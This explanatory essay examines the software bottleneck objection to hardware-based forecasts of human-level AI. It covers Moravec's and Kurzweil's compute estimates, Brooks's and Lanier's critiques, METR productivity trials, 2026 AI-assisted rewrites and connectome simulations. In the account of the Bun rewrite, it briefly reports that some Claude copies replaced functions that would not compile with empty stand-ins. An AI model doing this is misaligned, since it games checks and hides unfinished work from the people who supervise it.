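# The software bottleneck objection to hardware-driven AI forecasts

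## What do hardware-driven forecasts claim, and what does the software objection deny?

A hardware-driven forecast predicts when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach human level mainly from the growth of computing power. The forecaster estimates how fast a computer must run to do what a human brain does, then extends past trends to estimate when such a computer will exist or be cheap enough for ordinary use. The best-known forecasts come from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who began making them in the 1970s, and Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on speech recognition.

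Critics who raise the software bottleneck objection argue that the arrival of intelligent machines depends on when someone writes the necessary program, not on when the hardware is ready. A computer does what its program directs, and when these forecasts appeared, nobody had a program that would have made a faster computer intelligent. This became the main criticism once people stopped doubting the hardware. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), Kurzweil observed that the dispute three years earlier had been about hardware, and that the remaining doubts were about software.

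### Moravec's estimate

Engineers in the 1990s commonly measured a computer's speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step, such as adding two numbers. Other writers count operations per second. Instructions and operations are interchangeable for estimates this rough, so 1 MIPS is a million (10⁶) operations per second.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began from a piece of nervous tissue whose work engineers already knew how to imitate. The retina, the thin layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, detects edges and motion. It sends its results to the brain along about a million fibres, and Moravec took it to process about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for a single detection of the same sort. The rest is multiplication:

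- 1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions = 100 million instructions per image
- 100 million instructions × 10 images per second = 1,000 MIPS for the retina
- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000, the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's = 100 million MIPS for the brain

That last figure, 10¹⁴ operations per second, is Moravec's estimate of brain-equivalent compute, the processing speed a computer needs to do what a brain does. It assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons accomplish together. Simulating the neurons one by one would take more. Moravec cited chess as support. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. This support is weak because nobody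 had independently measured that fraction.

Most of the uncertainty lies in scaling up from the retina to the brain. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, which also includes comments by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), Anders Sandberg pointed out that the retina is flat and highly regular, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute far more. He roughly estimated 10¹⁰ MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure, by counting signals passing between columns of cortical cells. Moravec had earlier revised his estimate twice, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). He started with 10¹² operations per second, moved to 10¹³ by scaling up the retina by number of neurons, and reached 10¹⁴ by scaling it by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina.

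Errors of this size have a limited effect on the forecast dates, because computing power grows exponentially. A tenfold error in the brain estimate shifts the date by the time computing power takes to double a little more than three times. Moore's law is named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, who noted in 1965 that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year and in 1975 predicted a doubling every two years from then on. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, recommends reading the law more loosely, as the claim that the computing power a dollar buys, after inflation, grows exponentially. This reading fits the forecasts better, because it allows the trend to continue beyond any one kind of chip, as Kurzweil expected.

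Simple arithmetic roughly reproduces the dating step. Moravec put the power available to an individual AI program in 1998 at 500 MIPS. The target of 100 million MIPS is 200,000 times higher, or between 17 and 18 doublings. Power would reach the target around 2016 if it doubled every year, around 2024 if it doubled every 18 months, and around 2033 if it doubled every two years. Moravec himself predicted that suitable machines would appear in the 2020s, at a price of about $1,000. The price matters because, Moravec argued, supercomputers would be fast enough sooner, but nobody would tie up a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do.

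Earlier forecasts had been much bolder. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec found that computers were a million times too weak and thought the gap could close in ten years. This assumed a large, deliberate effort to build a machine that powerful. When no such effort came, he instead forecast when ordinary price declines would deliver the same power.

### Separate dates for hardware and software

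Hardware-driven forecasts claim that machine intelligence requires a fast enough computer, not that such a computer is automatically intelligent. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) calls the hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". It estimates the brain's computing power at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection. It gives the date when a $1,000 machine will have that much power as around 2023 in one passage and around 2020 in another. *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil's reply to the musician and computer scientist Jaron Lanier, published by Edge later in 2001, forecasts the hardware by 2020 and the software around 2030.

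Kurzweil also expected scientists to use those ten years to scan the brain in ever finer detail, model its several hundred regions one after another, and copy their methods into software. He thought thirty years was a conservative estimate for the modelling, and added that the small size of the human genome limits how complicated the brain's initial design can be. Bostrom, a philosopher, likewise wrote that superintelligence "requires software as well as hardware", and guessed that neuroscience might supply the necessary principles by about 2012.

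Moravec is the harder case, because the 1998 article gives only one date. Its premise is that AI programs improve about as fast as the computers available to researchers. On Moravec's account, AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because budgets shrank as fast as computers got cheaper, and the field made little progress. After 1990 the available power doubled yearly, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. The forecast therefore needs no separate date for software if software arrives at roughly the same time as the machines. Under questioning from Hanson, Moravec called computing power the "pacing factor" and granted that a good deal of engineering by trial and error would remain.

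| Forecast | Brain-equivalent compute (operations per second) | Hardware ready | Software ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 2020s, for about $1,000 | no separate date |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | 2004–2008 (low estimate) or 2015–2024 (high), in the best supercomputers | about 2012 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2020–2023, for $1,000 | around 2030 |

Hardware soon reached the low end of Bostrom's range. In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, more than Moravec's estimate for the brain, and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. A critic could fairly cite this as a case of hardware without software. Moravec could answer that AI researchers lacked access to such machines, as the 1998 article had predicted.

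### The objection as an argument

Kurzweil put the objection as sharply as any critic. Without the software, runs a talk titled *The Singularity*, "you just have an extremely fast calculator". Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Human-level AI needs both sufficient hardware and the right program, so it arrives on the later of the two dates.
2. The growth of computing power dates only the hardware.
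3. The program has to come from work of another kind, which does not speed up in step with hardware.
4. At its own pace, that work will finish well after the hardware is ready.
5. Therefore the program sets the date of human-level AI, and the growth of computing power gives at most an earliest possible date.

Everyone in this dispute agrees that a program is needed. The disagreement begins with the third premise. Moravec denies it, arguing that better hardware leads to better programs. Kurzweil concedes that the program will come later, but argues that the program's date can also be forecast because knowledge of the brain is growing exponentially too. The first premise is also complicated by its assumption that "sufficient hardware" is a fixed quantity. A more efficient program might do the same work on a slower machine, so the two dates may not be independent.

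The third premise is also where the critics part company with each other, because they give four different reasons for believing it.

One reason is that engineers write software too slowly. In *One Half of a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) describes it as a dogma of the computing world that Moore's law will speed up improvements in the quality of information systems as well as growth in their quantity. Lanier answers that real computers differ from the ideal computers of theory. They break for reasons that people cannot always analyse, and they are hard to improve because old design decisions are hard to undo. If engineers struggle to make ordinary programs reliable, a chip a thousand times faster will not help them program a mind.

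Another argument is that the mind must be understood before anyone can match it. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued this in 2011 against Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence transforms human life beyond recognition. *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, by the research group AI Impacts, summarizes their reasoning in terms of three routes to the software: understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They argue that duplication also requires understanding, since even a good scan is useless to someone who does not know how the scanned parts behave, and that science advances irregularly. They also claim that a natural system gets harder to understand the more is learned about it, which they call the complexity brake, and they apply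 this to AI research as well as to neuroscience.

A critic may hold instead that intelligence depends on a particular cognitive architecture, meaning the fixed organisation of a mind, including its parts, its forms of representation and how they interact. Wlodzislaw Duch, who took part in the same commentary as Hanson, wrote that speed and the proper structure of the machine are both necessary. Duch recalled that the "fifth generation" AI project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its computers would make, but that little had come of it. Duch thought speed might not solve problems such as representing complex knowledge and supplying common sense. On this view, everyday thinking needs a more complex structure than the fairly simple one that suits chess.

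Finally, human-level AI may require a new idea, and nobody can predict when someone will have it. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, held this view for decades. Moravec recalls him joking that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) reports that most AI researchers think new fundamental ideas are necessary and that "therefore it cannot be predicted" when human-level AI will come. Lanier took a related position in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), denying that fundamental intellectual achievement is inexorably speeding up.

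These reasons are easily confused, and a single author may hold several of them, but they are logically separate. McCarthy thought the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough, so he believed only ideas were missing. Someone might stumble on the right architecture without understanding why it works. If the problem is slow programming, forecasters should give a late date, but if a breakthrough is missing, they can't give a date at all. Different evidence also bears on each reason. If a machine matched people at some task and nobody could explain how, that would be evidence against the need for understanding, but it wouldn't show whether the machine needed a special design.

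### Written programs and learned programs

All four reasons depend on what it takes to get a program, which can be either written or learned. A person spells out the instructions of a written program, while the behaviour of a learned program is stored in numbers that training has adjusted. Moravec's 1998 article already describes the shift from written to learned programs in machines that read print. Around the end of the 1980s, these machines ran on computers of about 10 MIPS and relied on detectors that programmers had built by hand to recognise parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples.

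Most learned programs today are neural networks. A neural network is a large calculation made of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. The weights, with a few similar values, are the network's parameters, and large networks have many billions of them. Training begins with parameters set more or less at random. The computer runs an example through the network and compares the output with the desired one. It then works out how each parameter contributed to the error, usually by backpropagation, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this for an enormous number of examples. In 1998 Bostrom wrote that backpropagation worked well for networks of up to a few thousand units but scaled badly beyond that.

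Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers, each of which processes the output of the one before. Two designs recur in the history of the field. The LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory. During training, it learns what to store in that memory and what to discard. The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, compares the items in a passage directly with one another and calculates how much each should influence the others. It can do this for a whole training passage at once, which suits chips that perform many calculations in parallel. A language model is a neural network, now usually a transformer, trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It generates text by repeatedly predicting a token and adding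 it to the end.

People still write code, but it describes the network and the training procedure, not how to translate a sentence or recognise a face. In a passage that Simon Willison quotes, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compares the training data and the network's design to the source code a programmer writes, and training to the process that turns source code into a working program. *Karpathy: AI is changing Software Engineering* (Trencseni, 2025) gives the example of the car maker Tesla, which replaced hand-written rules with networks that learned to interpret images.

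A learned program uses computing power at two stages. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to produce the model, and running compute is what the model uses each time it answers. Moravec foresaw this division. He expected factory computers, perhaps a thousand times more powerful than a robot's own, to do the learning and then copy the results into every robot. The two stages have become less distinct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), as quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training.

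The distinction between running and training a model matters for reading the old forecasts, because brain-equivalent compute is a speed and so describes only running. An imaginary language model with 100 billion parameters needs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce one token, or 2 × 10¹¹ operations. Training takes about three times as many operations per token, because the computer must also calculate the corrections to the parameters, so training on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A computer with the speed that Moravec assigned to the brain could run this model at 500 tokens a second, but would need about 1,900 years to train it. One of Moravec's factory machines, a thousand times faster, would need about two years.

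## Did the slow progress of software engineering show that AI would be late?

Critics who expected AI to be late because engineers write software slowly could point to decades of slow progress. Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, gave the best-known explanation in *No Silver Bullet* (1986). He predicted that no single invention or management method would bring a tenfold improvement in software productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. Hardware performance per dollar had improved about a millionfold over the previous thirty years. Brooks regarded hardware as the anomaly because no other technology had ever improved so fast, and he concluded that nobody should expect software to keep pace.

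### Essential and accidental difficulty

Brooks divided the difficulty of programming into essential and accidental. Essential difficulty lies in the design, which specifies what data the program holds, what it does with them, and how its parts fit together. Accidental difficulty, so called because it is incidental to the task, comes from expressing that design in a form a machine can run. The great advances of the past had all reduced accidental difficulty. High-level languages, for example, let programmers write formulas and named steps instead of machine instructions, and most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity.

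The share of effort spent on accidental work limits how far such gains can go. If that share is *a*, a perfect tool that removed all accidental work would raise productivity by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). Productivity would double if accidental work were half the total, and a tenfold gain would require it to be at least nine tenths. Brooks believed that design already took most of the time, which would put the largest remaining gain below a factor of two.

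The same limit applies to faster computers. Brooks argued that programmers with workstations ten times faster would still spend most of their day thinking. If he was right, Moore's law barely speeds up the writing of programs, which is the premise the software bottleneck objection depends on.

Essential difficulty also grows with the size of the program. Buildings and computers contain many copies of the same elements, but when two parts of a program are alike, programmers merge them into one shared routine, so the remaining parts are all different. A bigger program therefore has more kinds of parts, and the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. Programs must also conform to rules that follow no general principle, such as a country's tax code, and users keep asking for changes. No one can draw a program the way an architect draws a floor plan, because it contains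 several overlapping patterns of connection.

Brooks expected little from AI as a remedy. He thought an expert system, a program that draws conclusions using rules collected from human specialists, might suggest tests or recall common mistakes. But the hard part of programming, in his words, is "deciding what to say, not saying it".

None of this was a forecast about machine intelligence, and Brooks thought steady work on many fronts could bring the tenfold gain that no single invention would. To conclude from the essay that AI will be late, a critic must also assume that the program for a mind would be a very large piece of software of the kind engineers design and write.

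### Lanier's case

Niklaus Wirth, the Swiss designer of the programming language Pascal, made a harsher complaint in 1995. He said that software gets slower more rapidly than hardware gets faster, which programmers now call Wirth's law. Lanier directed a similar complaint at Moravec and Kurzweil by name in his 2000 manifesto. He called it the "Great Shame" of computer science that people did not write software much better as computers got much faster.

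Lanier's main example was a program that indexed the files on a laptop so that the owner could search them by content. Around 1990 the indexing took about an hour. Ten years later, on a laptop that was faster in every way and had far more storage, it ran overnight.

Part of the explanation is that the work many computations require grows faster than the size of the problem. To put *n* words in alphabetical order, a good sorting method needs about *n* × log₂ *n* comparisons, or about 20 million for a million words and 2.7 billion for a hundred million words. A job 100 times larger therefore takes about 133 times as many comparisons. A method that compares every item with every other would need 10,000 times as many. With either method, a computer 100 times faster would still take longer to finish the larger job. Lanier added that the parts of a computer improve at different rates. Disk capacity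 had grown faster than the speed of the connections that carry data off the disks, so the connections became the bottleneck.

The other causes lie in how people build software. Lanier called programs brittle because a small mistake can stop a large one. Programs also accumulate legacy code, old code that is hard to replace because newer code depends on it. As a program grows, more effort goes into incompatibilities between pieces written at different times for different purposes. Lanier thought Moore's law made this worse, because companies rush out new versions to take advantage of faster chips, and rushed programmers do not plan for whoever will maintain the code later. If hardware kept improving for another twenty or thirty years while software stayed mediocre, he thought the result would be "a planet of helpdesks", with almost everyone alive looking after computers.

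Lanier also anticipated the reply that someone might run a neural network on an ordinary operating system and wait for Moore's law to make the network large and fast enough to rewrite the operating system. Lanier answered that in every known case, a layer of a system that can change quickly cannot change very much. For example, germs soon become resistant to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

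The indexing example is weaker than the rest of the case. The newer laptop had far more to index, and part of the delay came from its hardware. The example shows that people give faster computers bigger jobs, but the program itself may still have improved. The points about brittleness and legacy code do not depend on this example.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil answered with the example of speech recognition software. In 1985, a $5,000 program recognized 1,000 words, needed three hours of training by its user, and could not follow continuous speech. By 2001, a $50 program recognized 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training, and could take dictation at a natural pace. Kurzweil (2001) says in *The Human Machine Merger*, a talk given a year earlier, that one of his own companies made these products and that the improvement is typical of software. He responded to the complaint about slowness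 by inviting Lanier to try doing real work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He argued that programs respond slowly because users prefer new features to speed, and that not all complex programs are brittle, since software was already landing aircraft reliably.

This is a fair answer to the claim that software was getting worse, but not to Brooks. As Brooks pointed out, software costs a great deal to develop and almost nothing to copy. A larger market therefore lowers the price of each copy without making programmers more productive. This may partly explain the fall from $5,000 to $50.

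Kurzweil did estimate productivity directly, and his estimate supports Brooks. He recalled that teams of three or four people now did in a few months what a dozen or more had needed at least a year to do 25 years earlier. He thought software productivity doubled about every six years, and the price-performance of processors every year. At those rates, a decade improves processors a thousandfold but software productivity only about 3.2-fold, and software productivity takes twenty years to grow tenfold.

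Later in his reply, Kurzweil made a more fundamental argument, based on pattern recognition, his own field, where programmers typically used neural networks and other self-organising methods. Such programs can behave in subtle ways that their designers did not predict, and they can become more complex without the brittleness of explicit logic. Engineers do not write the complicated part of a learned program, so Kurzweil was denying the assumption that slow progress in programming would delay AI.

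### How much of a language model does anyone write?

Published code shows how little of a language model a person has to write. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT is a small teaching program that can train a copy of GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019. About 300 lines of it define the network, and about 300 more run the training. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters. At four bytes each, they fill about 500 megabytes, while 600 lines of code fill about 25 kilobytes. The parameters produced by training therefore take up about 20,000 times as much space as the code.

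The gap widens as models grow. The largest GPT-2 has about 1.56 billion parameters, and the same 300 lines define it. The programmer changes only three numbers: the number of layers from 12 to 48, the width of each layer from 768 to 1,600, and the number of attention heads, which compare tokens, from 12 to 25. Brooks observed that nobody can enlarge a program just by repeating the same elements in a larger size. That is still true of the programs engineers write, but engineers do enlarge neural networks this way.

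The method is short even without PyTorch, the very large library of neural-network code that nanoGPT's 600 lines rely on. Karpathy's microgpt, from 2026, has about 200 lines, uses no outside library, and includes its own version of backpropagation. Its network has only 4,192 parameters and learns to make up plausible names. PyTorch mainly makes the code faster, but that speed matters a great deal, because nobody could train a useful language model with microgpt.

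In his 2017 essay "Software 2.0", Karpathy had explained that this kind of programming would spread because, for many real problems, collecting examples of the desired behaviour is much easier than writing a program that produces it. He also warned that engineers may have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't.

A short program can still be hard to find, so these counts don't show whether writing those few hundred lines took a great idea. They do show that the slow progress of software engineering was poor evidence about when AI would arrive. Engineers did not have to write, debug and maintain a program as complicated as a mind, and their productivity did not have to grow a thousandfold before machines could translate text or write code.

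Lanier's other arguments had mixed success. A network's parameters are a layer that can change both quickly and greatly, since the same code will learn to produce English or computer programs depending on the training text. But the computation a language model needs does grow faster than the size of the problem. A standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a passage roughly quadruples the comparisons. Developers have met much of this demand by using more hardware.

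Brooks had come close to the idea in his advice to programmers. He wrote that the secret of the brain "is that it is grown, not built", and he advised them to grow their software too, by adding one small piece at a time to a system that already runs. Training grows software in a more literal sense than he proposed.

### Trials of programmers with AI

A language model still depends on a great deal of software that people write, now with much help from AI, to collect and clean training data, keep thousands of chips working together, and connect the finished model to files and websites. That code has all the difficulties Brooks listed, and problems with its reliability and upkeep can delay a project even when the model is good. AI advanced without first fixing the slow progress of software engineering, but it may now ease that problem if it makes programmers much more productive.

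METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this with a randomised trial. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. These were mature projects, with an average of 1.1 million lines of code. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Because the tasks were set in advance, AI could not appear helpful merely by producing more code.

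Tasks took programmers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Economists and machine learning specialists had predicted savings of nearly 40%. It was a hard setting for any tool to help in, because the programmers already knew the design of their projects thoroughly and had to meet high standards for new code. Becker and colleagues warned against extending the result to other settings or later models.

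Later models did better, but by then METR could no longer measure the effect well. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning group and 4% for the newcomers, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures a likely lower bound because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though the pay had also dropped to a third of the earlier rate, and 30% to 50% of participants said they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without, so the trial could not measure what would be a tenfold gain.

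METR (2026) also studied records of how seven of its staff used a coding agent (an AI system that edits and runs code by itself) in January 2026. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold on the tasks they gave the agent. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit, because a tenfold time saving on those tasks does not mean a tenfold increase in value. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers in a survey how much more value AI helped them create, since people with AI may take on different tasks.

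### The rewrites of 2026

Replacing old code wholesale used to be notoriously risky. In 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky called it the worst strategic mistake a software company could make, as *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) notes. By November 2026 the newsletter listed Shopify, X, Discord, Bun and GitHub among the organisations that had rewritten large programs or were doing so.

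Bun, which runs JavaScript programs, is the best documented case. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, spent about three hours working out translation rules with Anthropic's model Claude and tested them on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a piece of code, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another corrected them. The first full draft did not work at all. The copies then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, followed by the failures in Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks.

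Sumner supervised throughout. Early on, the copies overwrote one another's work, and later some of them replaced functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins. He corrected the instructions rather than the code. The new version passed every test after 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices. It introduced 19 known faults, which have since been repaired. One of them exposed an old mistake that Claude had copied from the Zig version. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, but there is outside evidence that the new version works. Willison (2026) looked inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found traces of the Rust version, already running on what he took to be millions of devices.

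The rewrite of Bun bears on two of Lanier's claims. The developer Mitchell Hashimoto, whom Willison (2026) quotes, concluded that programming languages no longer lock a project in as they used to, which removes one source of trouble with legacy software. Claude Code runs on Bun, so a neural network, under an engineer's direction, had rewritten a layer of software beneath its own tools. Lanier had used almost that scenario as an example of what Moore's law would not produce.

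GitHub, which hosts software projects, made a similar move with the program that runs its Copilot coding agent. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) says that a rewrite of this size, 800,000 lines of Rust, was not affordable before agents. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 batches of changes, with automated tests and human review, while GitHub kept releasing new versions. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) notes that headlines credited the rewrite to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use.

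### Brooks's tenfold standard

The Bun rewrite passes easily when measured in engineers' time. Sumner estimated that it would have taken three engineers about a year by hand. That is three person-years, about 100 times the 11 days it took with AI. The saving in money is smaller. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, the manual version would have cost $750,000, between four and five times the AI bill.

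Both projects, however, started with the essential work done. The old program and its tests already defined what the new one had to do, and Sumner deliberately kept Bun's design and behaviour almost unchanged. Translating a finished design from one language to another is nearly all accidental work in Brooks's sense, and his arithmetic allows very large gains on that kind of work. Claude also worked on some design problems that came up, such as deciding when each piece of memory should be released.

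For work that includes such decisions, the estimates are far lower. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Suppose they used to spend half their time coding and AI does not help with the other half. If the two kinds of work had to grow in fixed proportion, total output could at most double, as in Brooks's formula. But then the amount of code could not have more than doubled either, so Kwa inferred that extra code can partly make up for other work. On that basis, Kwa estimated that coding agents make these researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Others at METR disagree, and the true figure would be lower if AI writes wordier code or code that hardly anyone needs.

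Brooks's prediction therefore still holds for programming as a whole, though it has failed for translating existing programs. Brooks also allowed each new technology a decade to show its effect, and coding agents came into wide use only during 2025.

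## Must the mind be understood before it can be matched?

Even without having to write a mind line by line, engineers might still have had to understand minds well enough to know what to build. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves took that view in "The Singularity Isn't Near", which *MIT Technology Review* published in October 2011. They allowed that a singularity might happen one day, but not by Kurzweil's date of 2045. They argued that creating the software for it "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", in a passage that *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints.

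### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves expected that understanding to come late because of the complexity brake. In extracts quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2015), they explain that as researchers study a subject more deeply, they need ever more specialised knowledge and have to revise what they thought they knew. The brain is an extreme case because evolution shaped each of its structures for a particular job. Allen and Greaves did not think the brake would last forever, since the brain has a finite number of neurons and obeys the laws of physics. Until it eases, progress depends on powerful new theories, which arrive irregularly. One of their examples, listed by AI Impacts, is the discovery of long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a connection between neurons that are active together.

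The complexity brake most directly slows attempts to understand the brain, but it would also slow attempts to copy one. In a passage that appears in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, Allen and Greaves compared copying a brain to trying to simulate a bird's flight from only a diagram of its anatomy.

The remaining route was to build an equivalent from scratch, and Allen and Greaves faulted the order in which AI researchers had gone about it. Children acquire general knowledge first and then add specialised knowledge, whereas researchers had built systems with deep knowledge of one narrow area and then tried to combine them. Researchers had only begun to theorise about how to model uncertainty, rules of thumb, self-reflection and flashes of insight. Allen and Greaves expected this route to need "some new Nobel-quality theories", and predicted that people would still be wondering at the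 end of the century whether the singularity was near.

"Understanding" can mean several things, which makes the question harder to answer. Copying a brain requires knowing how neurons produce thought, while building a mind from scratch might require only a general theory of intelligence, which could apply to machines quite unlike brains. A third kind of understanding is knowing how a finished program reaches its answers. A programmer who writes every instruction usually knows this, but an engineer who trains a network may not.

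Another objection, from AI Impacts, is that the argument's claims are purely qualitative. Even a reader who accepts that progress is slow and that much remains to be done cannot tell from them whether the goal will be reached before or after 2045.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011) replied the following week in *Kurzweil Responds*, complaining that Allen and Greaves had borrowed the title of his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, apparently without reading it. They cited only his 2001 essay, although he had written the book to answer critics who said that software was "stuck in the mud" or that the brain was too complicated.

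Kurzweil's main argument against the brake was that the brain reuses the same designs, since the genome is too small to hold a separate one for every circuit. The extracts in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* put the number of pattern-recognising units in the cortex at around a billion, connected in massively repetitive ways. Scientists would then have far fewer designs to learn than the number of connections suggests. People also learn a great deal from experience, but he pointed out that AI systems can learn too.

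Kurzweil used an analogy to answer the charge that science advances irregularly. Nobody can predict the path of a single gas molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of the whole gas very precisely. He thought that individual research projects are similarly unpredictable, but that technology as a whole follows a smooth path. The analogy works for a trend that many interchangeable projects can sustain. For example, when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, they had a strong incentive to find another way to make computers smaller and cheaper. The analogy works less well if everything depends on one missing theory, because the behaviour of a gas doesn't depend on any single molecule. Kurzweil also cited a benchmark for planning software as evidence that algorithms improve quickly.

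The two sides were closer on the need for understanding than their titles suggest. Kurzweil denied that he wanted to simulate a brain without knowing what its parts did, but he added that much of AI had "progressed without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions". So in his view, brain science could speed up AI without being a precondition for it. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, went further, arguing that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand.

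### From wiring maps to working models

Neuroscientists have since tested part of Cannon's claim. In 1986, John White and colleagues published a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. About 25 years later, the neuroscientist Christof Koch observed that the complete diagram had still not explained how the worm "thinks", according to Scientific American's *In the Year 9595*.

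The map leaves out much of what matters. It shows that two cells connect, but not how each cell responds over time, and it misses chemical signals that spread between cells that aren't directly connected. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam adds that one neuron's electrical activity can make a neighbour fire even when nothing connects them. He also describes an IBM simulation of 1.6 billion neurons, which he compares to a cat's brain. The simulation needed 147,456 processors and ran about 600 times slower than real time. Its neurons only added up signals and fired, and Naam doubted that this was enough, since even an amoeba, a single cell, can hunt and remember where it found food.

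Work on the fruit fly has gone better. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a simulation in which every neuron added up its incoming signals and fired when the total passed a threshold. They estimated the strength of each connection from the number of contact points between the two cells. When they switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the simulation identified cells that make a fly extend its feeding tube, and tests on living flies confirmed most of its predictions. This shows that a crude model of the neurons can be enough to predict some behavior when the map is complete, although feeding is a fairly direct response and the simulation is not a working copy of a fly.

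Janne Lappalainen and colleagues, also in 2024, worked around the missing measurements. They built a neural network with the wiring of the fly's visual system, then trained the unknown properties of its cells and connections until the network could detect motion in videos. Many of the simulated neurons then responded as real ones had in earlier experiments.

Researchers have so far mapped only a fragment of the mouse brain. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of visual cortex containing about 84,000 neurons, roughly a thousandth of the brain's total. The researchers had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in that region while the mouse watched films. A related project trained a neural network on recordings from several mice, and the network could predict how neurons would respond to kinds of film it had not been trained on.

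Allen and Greaves were therefore right that a wiring map alone does not give a working mind, and nobody has copied a mammal's brain from one. But they thought only scientific knowledge could fill the gaps in a map, whereas training filled some of them in the fly and the mouse.

### What Aristo needed

Allen's own institute, the Allen Institute for AI, tested whether intelligence could be built from scratch. In 2014 it launched Project Aristo to answer school science questions, which seemed to require both knowledge and common sense. One question asks what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts. To answer that they move faster, a pupil has to know that melting involves heat and that heat speeds particles up.

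*Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016) describes a contest the Allen Institute for AI held to find out how well anyone's program could answer eighth-grade science questions, written for pupils of about 13. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%, and a simple search of Wikipedia scored 40.7%. To prevent teams from answering by hand, the organisers hid 2,583 real questions among almost 19,000 others, most of them generated as decoys. Of the 780 teams that took part, 170 submitted a final program.

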